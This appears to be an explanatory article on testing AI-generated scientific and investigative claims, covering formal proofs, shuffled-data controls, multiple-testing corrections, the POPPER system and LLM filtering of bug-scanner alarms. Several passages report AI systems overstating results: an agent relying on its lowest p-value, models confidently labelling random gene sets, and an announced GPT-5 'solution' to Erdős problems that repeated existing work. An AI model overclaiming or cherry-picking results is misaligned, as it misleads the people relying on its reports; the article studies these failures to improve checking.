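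The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. Readers could see what had changed because OpenAI had published the manuscripts in a public repository with a procedure for revisions, as the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains.

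None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is what we should expect if Lean code catches errors, since Lean would have rejected a step that failed because of a wrong sign. But a single error caused all three withdrawals, so they count as one case, which is too few to compare manuscripts with and without code.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, and people must still judge whether that statement is the one the paper claims. Xena illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation

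*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write the theorem in Lean looks right but accidentally allows zero. The resulting statement is false because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone stated the theorem only for values of *c* smaller than *a*, it would be trivially true, since *a*ⁿ alone is larger than *c*ⁿ. Lean would accept the short proof, and a careless reader could think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

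A Lean expert would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. In November, Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

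Xena's author thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. But a successful proof doesn't help rule out a mistake that makes a theorem trivial.

Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem whenever there was Lean code would be wrong about 13% of the time. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November, people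 had still not tested many of the papers systematically, according to Xena, which said there was no reason to expect failures.

The checking program could also contain a bug. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a brief surge of discoveries in Lean and its rivals. Lean's developers therefore recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner, one of those developers, also created a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

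For an ordinary user, a bug in the proof checker is a much smaller worry than a formal statement that means something other than the original claim. The same risk arises outside mathematics when someone replaces a vague connection with one that is easier to check. For example, someone who can't look up whether "both reports reflect the same anxiety" might instead check whether "both reports mention job losses." Confirming the second claim gives only limited support to the first.

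### Connections that nobody has recorded

A new connection is by definition missing from databases and other reference works, so failing to find support for it there is weak evidence that it is false.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often the database supports real connections. The table shows how much each result changes the odds that a connection is real, assuming the database seems to support 5% of false connections by accident.

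| Kind of connection | Real ones supported | Odds if supported | Odds if not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 90% | × 18 | × 0.11 |
| Little studied | 30% | × 6 | × 0.74 |
| New | 5% | × 1 | × 1 |

Finding no support in the database for a well-known connection cuts the odds that it is real to about a ninth of what they were. A new connection, like a false one, can have support there only by accident, so the odds stay the same whether or not we find any.

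This can make a filter look better than it is. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 proposed connections are real. If 15 of those are well known and five are new, keeping only the connections with support would leave about 14 real ones and 49 false ones. Precision would rise from 2% to 22%, and the filter would keep 69% of the real connections. But each new connection would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being kept, so nearly all the real connections the user got back would already be in the database.

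Wang and colleagues note that researchers increasingly study gene sets that overlap only slightly with known functions, because others have already analyzed the rest. GeneAgent's check is likely to be weakest for these sets, and its three labels may add to the problem. It can label a claim supported, partially supported or refuted, but it has no label for a claim about which the databases contain nothing useful. An accurate name can therefore be labeled refuted because the databases don't cover it. A checker should record "contradicted" and "not found" separately and discard a connection only when it is contradicted.

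A connection that is missing from the record isn't necessarily new, either. In 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all listed as open on a well-known website. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, said that "open" meant only that he wasn't aware of a solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. GPT-5 had found real solutions in existing papers, which was useful, but the claim that they were new was wrong.

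Proof checkers avoid this difficulty because they test the argument itself instead of looking for the conclusion in a record. Lean can check a proof of a new theorem just as it can check one from a textbook. But few connections between people, events or texts can be stated formally enough for a proof checker to test.

A database can still rule out a new connection. If nobody has ever identified who wrote two anonymous letters, no archive will contain the name, but it may show that the suspected author died before the date on one of them. To find such evidence, the investigator has to work out what else would be true if the connection were real, then look that up. If nothing in the record conflicts with the connection, it has passed a test it could have failed, though a false connection that implies few other facts would pass just as easily.

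## How can a claimed pattern be tested against chance?

A claimed pattern is more credible if the method that found it would rarely find an equally good one in data that has no real pattern. People can test this even for a new connection that isn't in any database. They can run the model on data with no pattern, check its claim on data it hasn't seen, count how many different results they would have accepted as a success, or require stronger evidence when they run many tests.

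### Shuffled copies

Suppose a company has 100 tables of sales figures and asks a model to find what drives sales in each one. To test the model, the company copies each table and shuffles the sales column in the copy. The copy contains the same numbers, but nothing in it has a real link to sales. The model then analyzes all 200 tables, each in a new conversation, without being told which are copies.

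If the model reports a pattern in 60 of the real tables and 45 of the copies, up to three quarters of its reports on the real tables may be false. Someone who saw only the results for the real tables would not know this.

In the worst case, three quarters of the reports are false, because the model often names the wrong cause even when a table contains a real one. If the model is always right when a table contains a real cause, at most 55% of its reports are false. At least 27 tables must then contain a real pattern, because 27 correct reports plus 33 false ones, from 45% of the other 73 tables, make the total of 60.

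With 100 tables of each kind, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model may be only slightly better at spotting real patterns than at inventing them. The test also can't identify which of the 60 reports are false.

The copies should look as much like the real data as possible. Sales that grew steadily for years look like noise after shuffling, and a model may reject the copy for that reason alone. Models were much less likely to call a random series random when it increased, so a fairer copy would drift upward at random.

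A pattern can also be real but too weak to matter. Rewolinski and colleagues tested for this by replacing the shuffled copies with artificial data in which the other columns explained only 1% of the variation in the outcome. On two of the five datasets where the agent's yes had seemed well supported, about soccer players' red cards and mortgage lending, the agent leaned toward yes on the weak data as well, so its yes on those two isn't reliable evidence of an effect large enough to act on.

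One run of the agent isn't enough, because at least one run produced a yes for each of the 11 real datasets. Five runs were enough to classify most of the datasets, but the three most ambiguous ones needed far more. A second agent read the analyses and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, but this was a poor substitute for repeating them. On the shuffled data, its estimates correlated with the actual frequencies at only 0.18.

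### Random genes

The tests of GeneAgent included no random genes, but Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues had already used random genes to test five models without database access in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (2024). They prompted the models to name the most prominent process in a set of genes and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. If no process stood out, the models were to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a score of 0.

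One test used 100 sets of genes that share a known process. Each set also had a half-random version, with half the genes from the original process and half picked at random, and a fully random version.

GPT-4 named 98% of the real sets with medium or high confidence and declined to name 87% of the random ones. Gemini Pro was about as good as GPT-4 at naming the real sets, but both it and Mixtral were falsely confident about random sets, even though they were also allowed to decline. The results are dated, since these models are from 2023, but they show that two models with similar scores on real sets can behave very differently on random ones.

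Hu and colleagues also ran a standard enrichment analysis, the kind of category search that g:Profiler performs. It found a significant category in 15% of the random sets, compared with a false-positive rate of 13% for GPT-4. It always found the right category for the real sets, but this was nearly inevitable because those sets came from the database it searched.

The two methods differed more on the half-random sets. Enrichment analysis usually still found a significant category, while GPT-4 became less confident. Hu and colleagues correctly describe GPT-4 as the more conservative method, but half of the genes in these sets did share a process, and a researcher with noisy data might prefer the method that finds it.

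The 13% also helps interpret GPT-4's answers about real experiments. GPT-4 confidently named 133 of 300 sets of genes that had changed together in an experiment or whose proteins interact. If none of the 300 had a common function and GPT-4 treated them like random sets, it would have named about 39. So at most about 29% of the 133 names are false for this reason. Of the 260 sets that enrichment analysis couldn't explain, GPT-4 named 97, and the same calculation gives up to 34 false names, or 35%.

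These estimates could be too low. Genes from one experiment may share superficial features even when they share no function, which would make a model more likely to name a function for them than for random genes.

A newer version of the test gave a much worse result. In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced more and more of the genes in 4,146 known sets with random ones. They asked GPT-4o for up to five functions per set. The model's average confidence was 0.75 for intact sets and 0.69 for completely random ones. At every level of randomness, it gave at least 99% of the functions the prompt allowed, so it hardly ever declined to suggest one.

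The change of model may not be the reason, because Tan and colleagues had also modified the prompt. Asking for up to five functions may imply that there are some to find.

The next step was a statistical test of each proposed function. A program turned descriptions of the genes and the function into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and checked whether the genes in the set were closer to the function than other genes were. The proposed function passed for 83.2% of intact sets, 43.2% of sets in which half the genes were random, and 6.4% of sets in which all of them were. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a set is intact, rather than fully random, by 13. GPT-4o's own confidence score barely distinguishes the two.

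Researchers can also use random genes to test a single claim. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checks three claims that an AI system called KOSMOS made about radiation biology. One was that the activity of 12 genes helps predict how patients will fare. Many groups of genes may predict an outcome to some extent, so the paper compared those 12 with thousands of random groups of the same size. Of the three claims, one was a clear success, one failed and one was ambiguous.

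### Predictions about unseen texts

Checking a particular pattern against new data tests it more directly. Before looking at the data, the user writes down what the pattern predicts and which result would count against it. For example, Gemini's rule for 2, 33, 9, 25 and 51 predicts that the next number is 81.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that separates proposing patterns from testing them. The user supplies two collections of texts, such as reviews of two airlines, and explains what they want to learn. The system looks for descriptions that fit texts in one collection more often than texts in the other.

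The system uses only half of the texts in each collection. GPT-3 reads samples from that half and proposes 60 descriptions, such as "mentions lack of legroom". A second model, Flan-T5, judges whether each description fits each text, and the system discards descriptions whose better fit to one collection could easily be due to chance. People then test the results on the other half of the texts.

The system produced 3,296 descriptions for 675 pairs of collections. Testing them all would have cost too much, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 that seemed relevant and likely to succeed, then paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to judge them on hidden texts. Thirteen passed, but the pass rate among the other 3,275 would probably be lower because of how the 21 were picked.

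The table shows five of the 13. Each figure is the percentage-point difference between the two collections in how often the description fits.

| Description | More common in | Flan-T5, first half | People, hidden half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | Obama's speeches, compared with Trump's | 35 | 16 |
| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | Trump's speeches, compared with Obama's | 19 | 9 |
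| Has an informal tone | One language program's errors, compared with another's | 24 | 8 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | Reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline | 38 | 16 |
| Mentions children or family | Women's happy moments, compared with men's | 11 | 8 |

All five differences shrank, four of them by more than half. Patterns often look weaker in new data because the first test favors those that happened to fit the original sample. But the judges also changed from a model to people, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the new texts.

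Zhong and colleagues also tested the checking step on 300 artificial problems with known answers. The text collections in each problem differed in two ways, such as topic and language, and the user wanted to know about only one of them. The system was right 8% of the time when it picked one of GPT-4's proposed descriptions at random, and 27% of the time when it picked the one Flan-T5 scored highest. Flan-T5 scored the descriptions on the same texts GPT-4 had used to propose them, so the check helped even without fresh data, but most answers were still wrong.

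Users can test a vague connection in a similar way by turning it into a guessing game. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) scores a description by taking one random text from each collection and checking whether the description shows which is which. With a useless description, guesses are right half the time. Suppose a model says that one newspaper's editorials are more anxious about the future than another's. A judge could read 20 new pairs of editorials without the newspapers' names and pick the more anxious one in each. Guessing would give 15 or more right answers only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence for the difference.

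The test data must be new to the model as well as to the user. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that their agent may have seen the published datasets during training. A model could then "predict" a published result by repeating what was in its training data. Private data, or data collected after the model's training ended, avoid this problem.

### How many solutions would have passed?

When there are no new data to test a pattern on, as with a single coded letter or an ancient book, people can compare the amount of evidence with how much freedom the method had to fit it.

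A fourth-degree polynomial can fit any five numbers because it has five adjustable parameters. A rule that adds the same amount each time has only two, the starting number and the step. If the rule fits five numbers, the last three are evidence for it. Three random numbers from 1 to 99 would match its predictions at most about once in a million tries.

The mathematician Claude Shannon applied the same idea to secret messages in 1949. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another, the same one every time. Nearly all of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys decode a message into gibberish, but if the message is short, some wrong keys will produce readable text by chance.

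Shannon called the length at which only one readable solution is expected the unicity distance:

unicity distance = log₂(number of keys) / redundancy per letter

For a substitution cipher, the logarithm is 88.4 bits. Redundancy measures how much a language differs from random letters. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the surrounding letters make it partly predictable. The redundancy is therefore about 3.2 bits per letter, and dividing 88.4 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters.

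With 20 letters, the same arithmetic gives about 22 million keys that produce readable text. Many of these keys produce the same text because a message that short doesn't use the whole alphabet, but a solver could still choose among many readings. With 40 letters, the expected number of accidental solutions is about one trillionth.

Unicity distance helps to judge the solutions to old ciphers that people found with AI in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter contains two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, far more text than would be needed to test a solution to a simple substitution cipher. But a cipher with more signs needs a longer message. If 500 different signs could each stand for any letter, the unicity distance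 would be about 730 letters.

Church also went over the solution for several evenings and asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. The decoded letter gives the positions of French and allied troops, which historians can compare with other records. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. If a message is shorter than its unicity distance, no solver can show from the text alone that one reading is right.

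A shorter cipher from a 17th-century book by Thomas Urquhart, just 64 numbers long, is harder to judge. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Claude solved it within a day. If each number stands for one letter and a single rule turns them all into English, the 64 letters have about 205 bits of redundancy, and each yes-or-no choice in designing the rule uses up one bit. Even with 20 such choices, an accidental solution would then be almost impossible.

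The evidence would disappear if the solver could choose separately at every number. With about nine options at each number, those choices would use up the full 3.2 bits per letter, and a readable message would probably turn up by chance. Anyone checking such a solution should therefore ask whether one rule produced every letter or the solver made exceptions.

A reader commenting on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) raised a different doubt, saying that the British Library's copy of the book doesn't contain the cipher. Another commenter, kjfriedo (2026), replied that a 1653 copy in Scotland does, and that Claude's method gives the same result with an 1834 edition. These are only blog comments, but they address the right issue, since the edition is one of the things the solver is free to choose.

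### The Bible code

The best-known dispute about free choices concerns the Book of Genesis. In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published a study of words spelled by letters at equal intervals in the Hebrew text, such as every tenth letter. They reported that the names of famous rabbis tended to appear close to the dates of their birth or death. They compared the true pairing of names and dates with 999,999 random pairings and calculated that chance would produce such a strong result only about 16 times in a million.

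The study therefore had a control with shuffled data. It also had a kind of fresh data, because the published result came from a second list of rabbis that the researchers drew up after their first.

Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai answered in 1999 that the result reflected the choice of names. Medieval rabbis had several names and titles, with more than one spelling, and somebody had to decide which to include. The critics made such choices differently and obtained a similar result from a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. Witztum and colleagues replied that an independent scholar had chosen the names, but the critics found no sign of a code in new experiments of their own.

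A fairly small number of choices can produce a result like this. Sixteen yes-or-no decisions allow 65,536 versions of a study. If each has a 16-in-a-million chance of such a strong result, we should expect about one to have it by luck. The versions overlap, so in practice it may take more decisions, but a list of dozens of rabbis allows plenty. Shuffling the dates doesn't correct for this if someone has already picked the names that fit the true dates.

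A language model looking for something in common between two well-documented subjects has even more freedom, and it can try many analyses in minutes. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, warn that the missing evidence is often an analysis that would have refuted the claim, but nobody ran or published it. They want agents to search for ways a claim could fail instead of building the most compelling case for it.

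Deciding in advance what counts as a finding removes some of this freedom. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (Dutta, Obusan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that reported a "gain in binding" between a protein and a variant of a stretch of DNA. The estimated probability of binding was 0.7% for the usual version and 0.09% for the variant. The probability fell, and although the ratio is large, neither version is likely to bind the protein. The paper's system now uses a program to make this decision, and the program never reports a change in binding when both probabilities are below 50%.

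### A stricter standard for more tests

Statisticians usually measure how surprising a result is with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if there is no real connection. Researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 5%. In 20 independent tests of connections that aren't real, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.25%, which keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5% or less. Real connections have to meet this stricter threshold too, so the tests are more likely to miss them.

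The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. Instead of trying to prevent every false positive, it limits the expected share of false ones among the accepted results. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and multiplies each one's rank, divided by the number of tests, by the share of false results that the user will tolerate. It then finds the last p-value that is no higher than this limit and accepts it along with every lower one. Zhong and colleagues used it on their 21 descriptions, tolerating 10%. For 13 to pass, the 13th p-value had to be no higher than 13/21 of 10%, or about 6.2%. (The paper gives the cutoff as 7%.)

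The table applies both methods to the earlier example of 1,000 proposed connections, 20 of which are real. It assumes that the tests are independent, that their results follow a bell curve, and that each test has a 90% chance of accepting a real connection at the usual 5% standard.

| Standard | Real connections accepted | False connections accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value below 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
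| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% tolerated | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 3.4 | 0.05 | 99% |

Without a correction, most of the accepted connections are false. The Bonferroni correction removes nearly all the false ones but also five sixths of the real ones. Benjamini–Hochberg looks like the better compromise for a search whose results will be checked further.

Either method works only if it counts every test that was run, including unreported ones. Rewolinski and colleagues found that one reason their agent sometimes found strong effects in shuffled data was that it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. The five functions that GPT-4o proposed for each gene set raise the same problem. If each function for a random set has a 6.4% chance of passing and the chances are independent, about 28% of random sets will have at least one function that passes.

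### Multiplying e-values

An agent investigating a single claim may not know how many tests it will run, because it decides after each result whether to continue. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system designed for this situation. It uses e-values, which let an agent stop at any point without raising the error rate.

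An e-value is a number, zero or higher, that averages no more than 1 when there is no real connection. It resembles the payout from a $1 bet that a connection exists, at odds that give no profit on average if it doesn't. The agent bets its whole payout from each test on the next, so the e-values multiply. If there is no connection, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average payout would be more than $1.

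For a 5% error rate, the agent accepts the connection when the product of the e-values reaches 1/0.05, or 20. Suppose three tests give e-values of 3, 2.5 and 4. The running product is 3, then 7.5, then 30, so the agent accepts the connection after the third test, although no single test would have been enough.

POPPER works through these steps:

1. A language model proposes a test of something that should hold if there is no connection. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data, but not the data.
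2. Another step rates how relevant the test is and rejects it if the rating is too low.
3. A second agent writes a program to run the test and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the running total by it.
5. If the total reaches the threshold, the system accepts the connection. Otherwise it tries another test, up to a fixed limit.

The conversion formula is *e* = *κp*^(*κ*−1), where *κ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The figures in the paper's main example match *κ* = 0.5, which gives

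*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

A p-value of 5% becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of 0.0625% to reach an e-value of 20. Being free to stop at any time therefore requires stronger evidence.

In the example, POPPER tested whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to communicate.

| Test | p-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 system? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
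| Do ZAP70 and related genes become active in the same tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the system? | none | – |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The last p-value converts to about 23, which would have raised the total from 2.67 to about 61. The printed total is half that, so the system seems to have treated the third test, which produced no p-value, as if its p-value were 1.

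Under this formula, a failed test can at most halve the total, so one very low p-value can outweigh several tests that found nothing. Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the hypothesis that there is no connection, not the connection itself, so it doesn't fully meet Fa and Culjak's demand for tests that could refute the claim.

### Irrelevant tests and handpicked data

The guarantee depends on two conditions that a language model can easily break. The first is that each test must be relevant, meaning that if there is no connection, whatever the test assumes must also be true.

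Suppose an agent wants to show that one person wrote two anonymous letters, and it tests whether both contain more commas than random text does. They almost certainly do, so the p-value is very small and the e-value very large. But nearly all letters contain more commas than random text, whoever wrote them, so the result doesn't support the claim that one person wrote both, even though the statistics are correct.

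Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the relevance check on shuffled data, allowing an error rate of 10%. DiscoveryBench contains claims from published research in several fields, and the other two collections cover genes that regulate immune proteins.

| False claims accepted | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

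The full system stayed close to the limit and accepted between 58% and 64% of the real claims. Without the check, it accepted about a third of the false claims about genes. Shuffling a column doesn't change its average, for example, so an irrelevant test of that average could still give a very low p-value.

The relevance check is done by a language model, which was slightly too generous. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while three of the researchers rated 77% that way. When Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims about interleukin-2. These models are now old, but the example shows that a mathematical guarantee is of little use if the model running the tests doesn't meet the guarantee's conditions.

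The second condition is that the agent must choose each test before it sees the data for that test, which is why POPPER shows the designer only the names and descriptions. Suppose an agent instead looks at ten independent datasets in every round and uses the one with the lowest p-value. When there is no connection, the average e-value is then about 2.8 instead of 1. After three rounds, the average total is about 23, above the threshold of 20. A few huge totals account for much of that average, but the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

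The p-values also have to be valid, because no later correction can repair a p-value from the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.4 identified extreme values in a dataset but still used linear regression, which a few extreme values can distort. The model reported a discovery, while a test based on the rank order of the values found nothing significant.

Even when POPPER works as intended, it limits errors for only one claim at a time. If it tested 1,000 claims, 20 of them real, and performed as it did on DiscoveryBench, it would accept about 13 real claims and 101 false ones, so only 11% of the accepted claims would be real. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 claims at 5% would raise the threshold for accepting a claim from 20 to 20,000. Huang and colleagues leave control of the share of false discoveries to future work.

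Ruling out chance doesn't explain why a pattern exists. Suppose researchers scan patients' brains at one hospital and healthy people's brains at another. A difference between the scanners would look like an effect of the disease. The false effect would reappear in new scans from the same hospitals and disappear if someone shuffled the diagnoses, just as a real effect would, so tests against chance wouldn't expose it.

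*CONFIRM* (2026) addresses this problem in brain imaging and reports that language models acting as judges endorse such findings even when the information they are given shows that the hospitals differ. In its system, a model writes the analysis plan before it has access to any results, a program carries out the plan, and five fixed checks determine whether the model may report the finding. The system wrongly supported at most 3% of test cases with deliberate flaws, compared with 23–38% for the alternatives. The checks can catch only the kinds of flaw that their programmers anticipated.

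## How many false positives do validation passes remove in practice?

In published tests, validation passes have removed between about a tenth and nearly all of the false positives. The highest figures come from tests in which language models filtered alarms from conventional scanning programs. Few studies have measured how well a pass filters a model's own guesses, and the reductions there have generally been smaller.

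Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some UK business leaders already use one AI to check another. In a survey by the research company GWI, on which the article is based, 56% of leaders said they had relied on AI output for an important decision and later found the output false or misleading.

### Filtering a scanner's alarms

Static analysis tools search a program's code for possible bugs without running it. They raise many false alarms because their designers would rather flag harmless code than miss a real bug. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms from a tool used at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers and reviewers had examined every alarm by hand and found 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms.

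Simply asking a model whether each alarm was real barely helped. The four models tested removed between 26% and 52% of the false alarms, but they also discarded between 16% and 38% of the real bugs, so the share of alarms that were real rose only from 24% to between 26% and 29%.

Du and colleagues then gave the models more information, using two methods. LLM4SA adds hundreds of lines of surrounding code. LLM4PFA uses program analysis to work out what must be true for the code to reach the suspected bug, and the model judges whether that can happen. For example, a tool may warn that a function could divide by zero. If an earlier line exits the function whenever the divisor is zero, the alarm is false.

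The table shows the results for two of the four models.

| Method | False alarms removed, GPT-4o | Real bugs kept, GPT-4o | False alarms removed, Claude Opus 4 | Real bugs kept, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 45% | 66% | 26% | 83% |
| With worked examples | 43% | 64% | 72% | 74% |
| LLM4SA | 84% | 84% | 89% | 72% |
| LLM4PFA | 98% | 75% | 94% | 88% |

Across all four models, LLM4PFA removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept 75–88% of the real bugs. The version with Claude would cut the 433 alarms, 328 of them false, to about 112, of which about 92 would be real. Because two people look at each false alarm, reviewers spend about 20 minutes on it, or about 109 hours on all 328. The Claude version takes 17 seconds and costs 12 cents per alarm.

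Du and colleagues suggest that the version with DeepSeek-R1 could replace a round of human review without making the process less reliable. That claim seems too generous, because this version discards 14% of the real bugs.

The dataset may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Du and colleagues excluded alarms with incomplete code, which are probably the hardest for a filter that relies on the surrounding code. More than 90% of the tool's warnings were false, counting the excluded records. If only 10% of the alarms were real, the Claude version's precision would be about 62%, compared with 83% on the test set.

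LineVul, an older machine-learning tool in the same study, classified every alarm as false, so it was right 76% of the time but found none of the real bugs.

*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) reports a similarly large reduction with a simpler design. Semgrep, a program that looks for risky patterns in code, scanned 2,740 Java test cases from a public security benchmark. A language model then read the source file behind each alarm. False alarms fell by 89%, from 560 to 64, while recall fell by 3.1%. Judging by the published scores, the model discarded about 40 of the roughly 1,270 real vulnerabilities Semgrep had found.

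If the model's reply is missing or unreadable, QASecClaw keeps the alarm, which protects recall. QASecClaw's test was easier than the one at Tencent. The files are short enough for the model to read 15 at a time, and the model may have seen the benchmark during training because it is public.

### One verdict for a whole group

Scanners often combine related alarms into one alert. A checker that judges the alert as a whole can't remove a false alarm without also removing any real ones grouped with it. Sun, Yao and colleagues measured this effect in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (2026) using Burp Suite, which tests running websites by sending them requests.

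On two practice websites with deliberate flaws, Burp flagged 91 requests, of which 70 revealed real vulnerabilities and 21 were false alarms. It grouped the requests into about 30 alerts, and all the false alarms were in about five alerts that also contained real vulnerabilities.

| What the model judged | False alarms removed (of 21) | Real vulnerabilities kept (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alerts, best result | 9 | 45 |
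| Single requests | 10 | 48 |
| Single requests, with more detailed instructions | 10 | 54 |

A checker that judges requests one at a time can still give every request in a group the same verdict, so this approach should never limit it. But here, judging requests individually removed only one more false alarm. The advantage of the detailed instructions could also be luck, and Sun and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison would need about 200 false alarms.

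With the detailed instructions, the checker removed 10 of the 12 false alarms about SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, but no false alarms of any other kind. It also removed 13 of the 18 reports of real SQL injection vulnerabilities. A harmless request and a successful attack can both produce database errors that look much the same in the website's reply.

The checker did even worse on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in a visitor's browser. It removed none of the four false alarms, but it did remove three of the 16 real vulnerabilities. Better instructions wouldn't fix this, because the checker had only the text of the reply, and only a browser can show whether the code runs.

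The model removed seven false positives when it judged replies that Burp had saved earlier, and ten when the system sent each request again and gave the model the new reply.

Sun and colleagues also had six models search all 200 test cases for vulnerabilities on their own. The models found 95–100% of the real ones but also flagged 50–85% of the harmless cases, compared with 19% for Burp. Because of these false positives, Sun and colleagues use a scanner for the search and models only to check its alarms.

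### Filtering a model's own labels

The filters at Tencent, in QASecClaw and on the practice websites all check alarms raised by conventional programs, whose mistakes differ from a language model's. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test because a language model makes the guesses.

Security companies publish reports on how malicious software behaves. Analysts make these reports searchable by labeling them with entries from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Each label is a claimed connection between the behavior in a report and a known technique.

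Models often make this connection on too little evidence. When a report described a malicious file arriving on a computer, one earlier system added the label for an attachment in a targeted email, even though the report stated that nobody knew how the file arrived.

In MEvince, GPT-4o extracts evidence from the report, compares it with candidate techniques, and accepts or rejects each one. The validation pass, a program with fixed rules, then checks whether each accepted label cites behavior that the report describes and meets the requirements for that technique. It uses no evidence beyond the report and the catalog.

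Researchers compared the labels before and after a validation pass, keeping everything else the same. Across 55 reports, the pass removed 25 false labels and 3 true ones. Average precision rose only from 0.366 to 0.384, and average recall fell from 0.308 to 0.302.

The answer key for the 55 reports contains 503 labels, so these averages suggest that GPT-4o had accepted roughly 155 true labels and 270 false ones. The pass therefore removed about 9% of the false labels and 2% of the true ones.

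The program was usually right when it rejected a label, but it rejected too few to make much difference. Of the 28 labels it removed, 25 were false, whereas removing 28 at random would have caught about 18 false ones. For example, GPT-4o labeled one report with a technique for sending out stolen data through an alternative protocol, but the passage it cited didn't mention any protocol, and the program rejected the label.

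Some of the remaining labels counted as false may be correct, because the answer key can leave out behavior that a report describes. True precision could therefore be higher than measured, both before and after the pass.

### Checking what cited papers establish

A recent test of literature searches had a much better result. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) studied researchers asking a model whether anyone has already answered a question. The models tended to exaggerate what related papers had established, so open questions sounded partly answered. This is another kind of false connection, between a question and a paper that doesn't answer it.

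Zyskind took 40 questions from newly accepted papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. All six leading systems tested had a gap of at least 30 percentage points between these two rates. In a wider comparison of 22 models, more capable ones tended to classify questions more accurately but also to have larger gaps.

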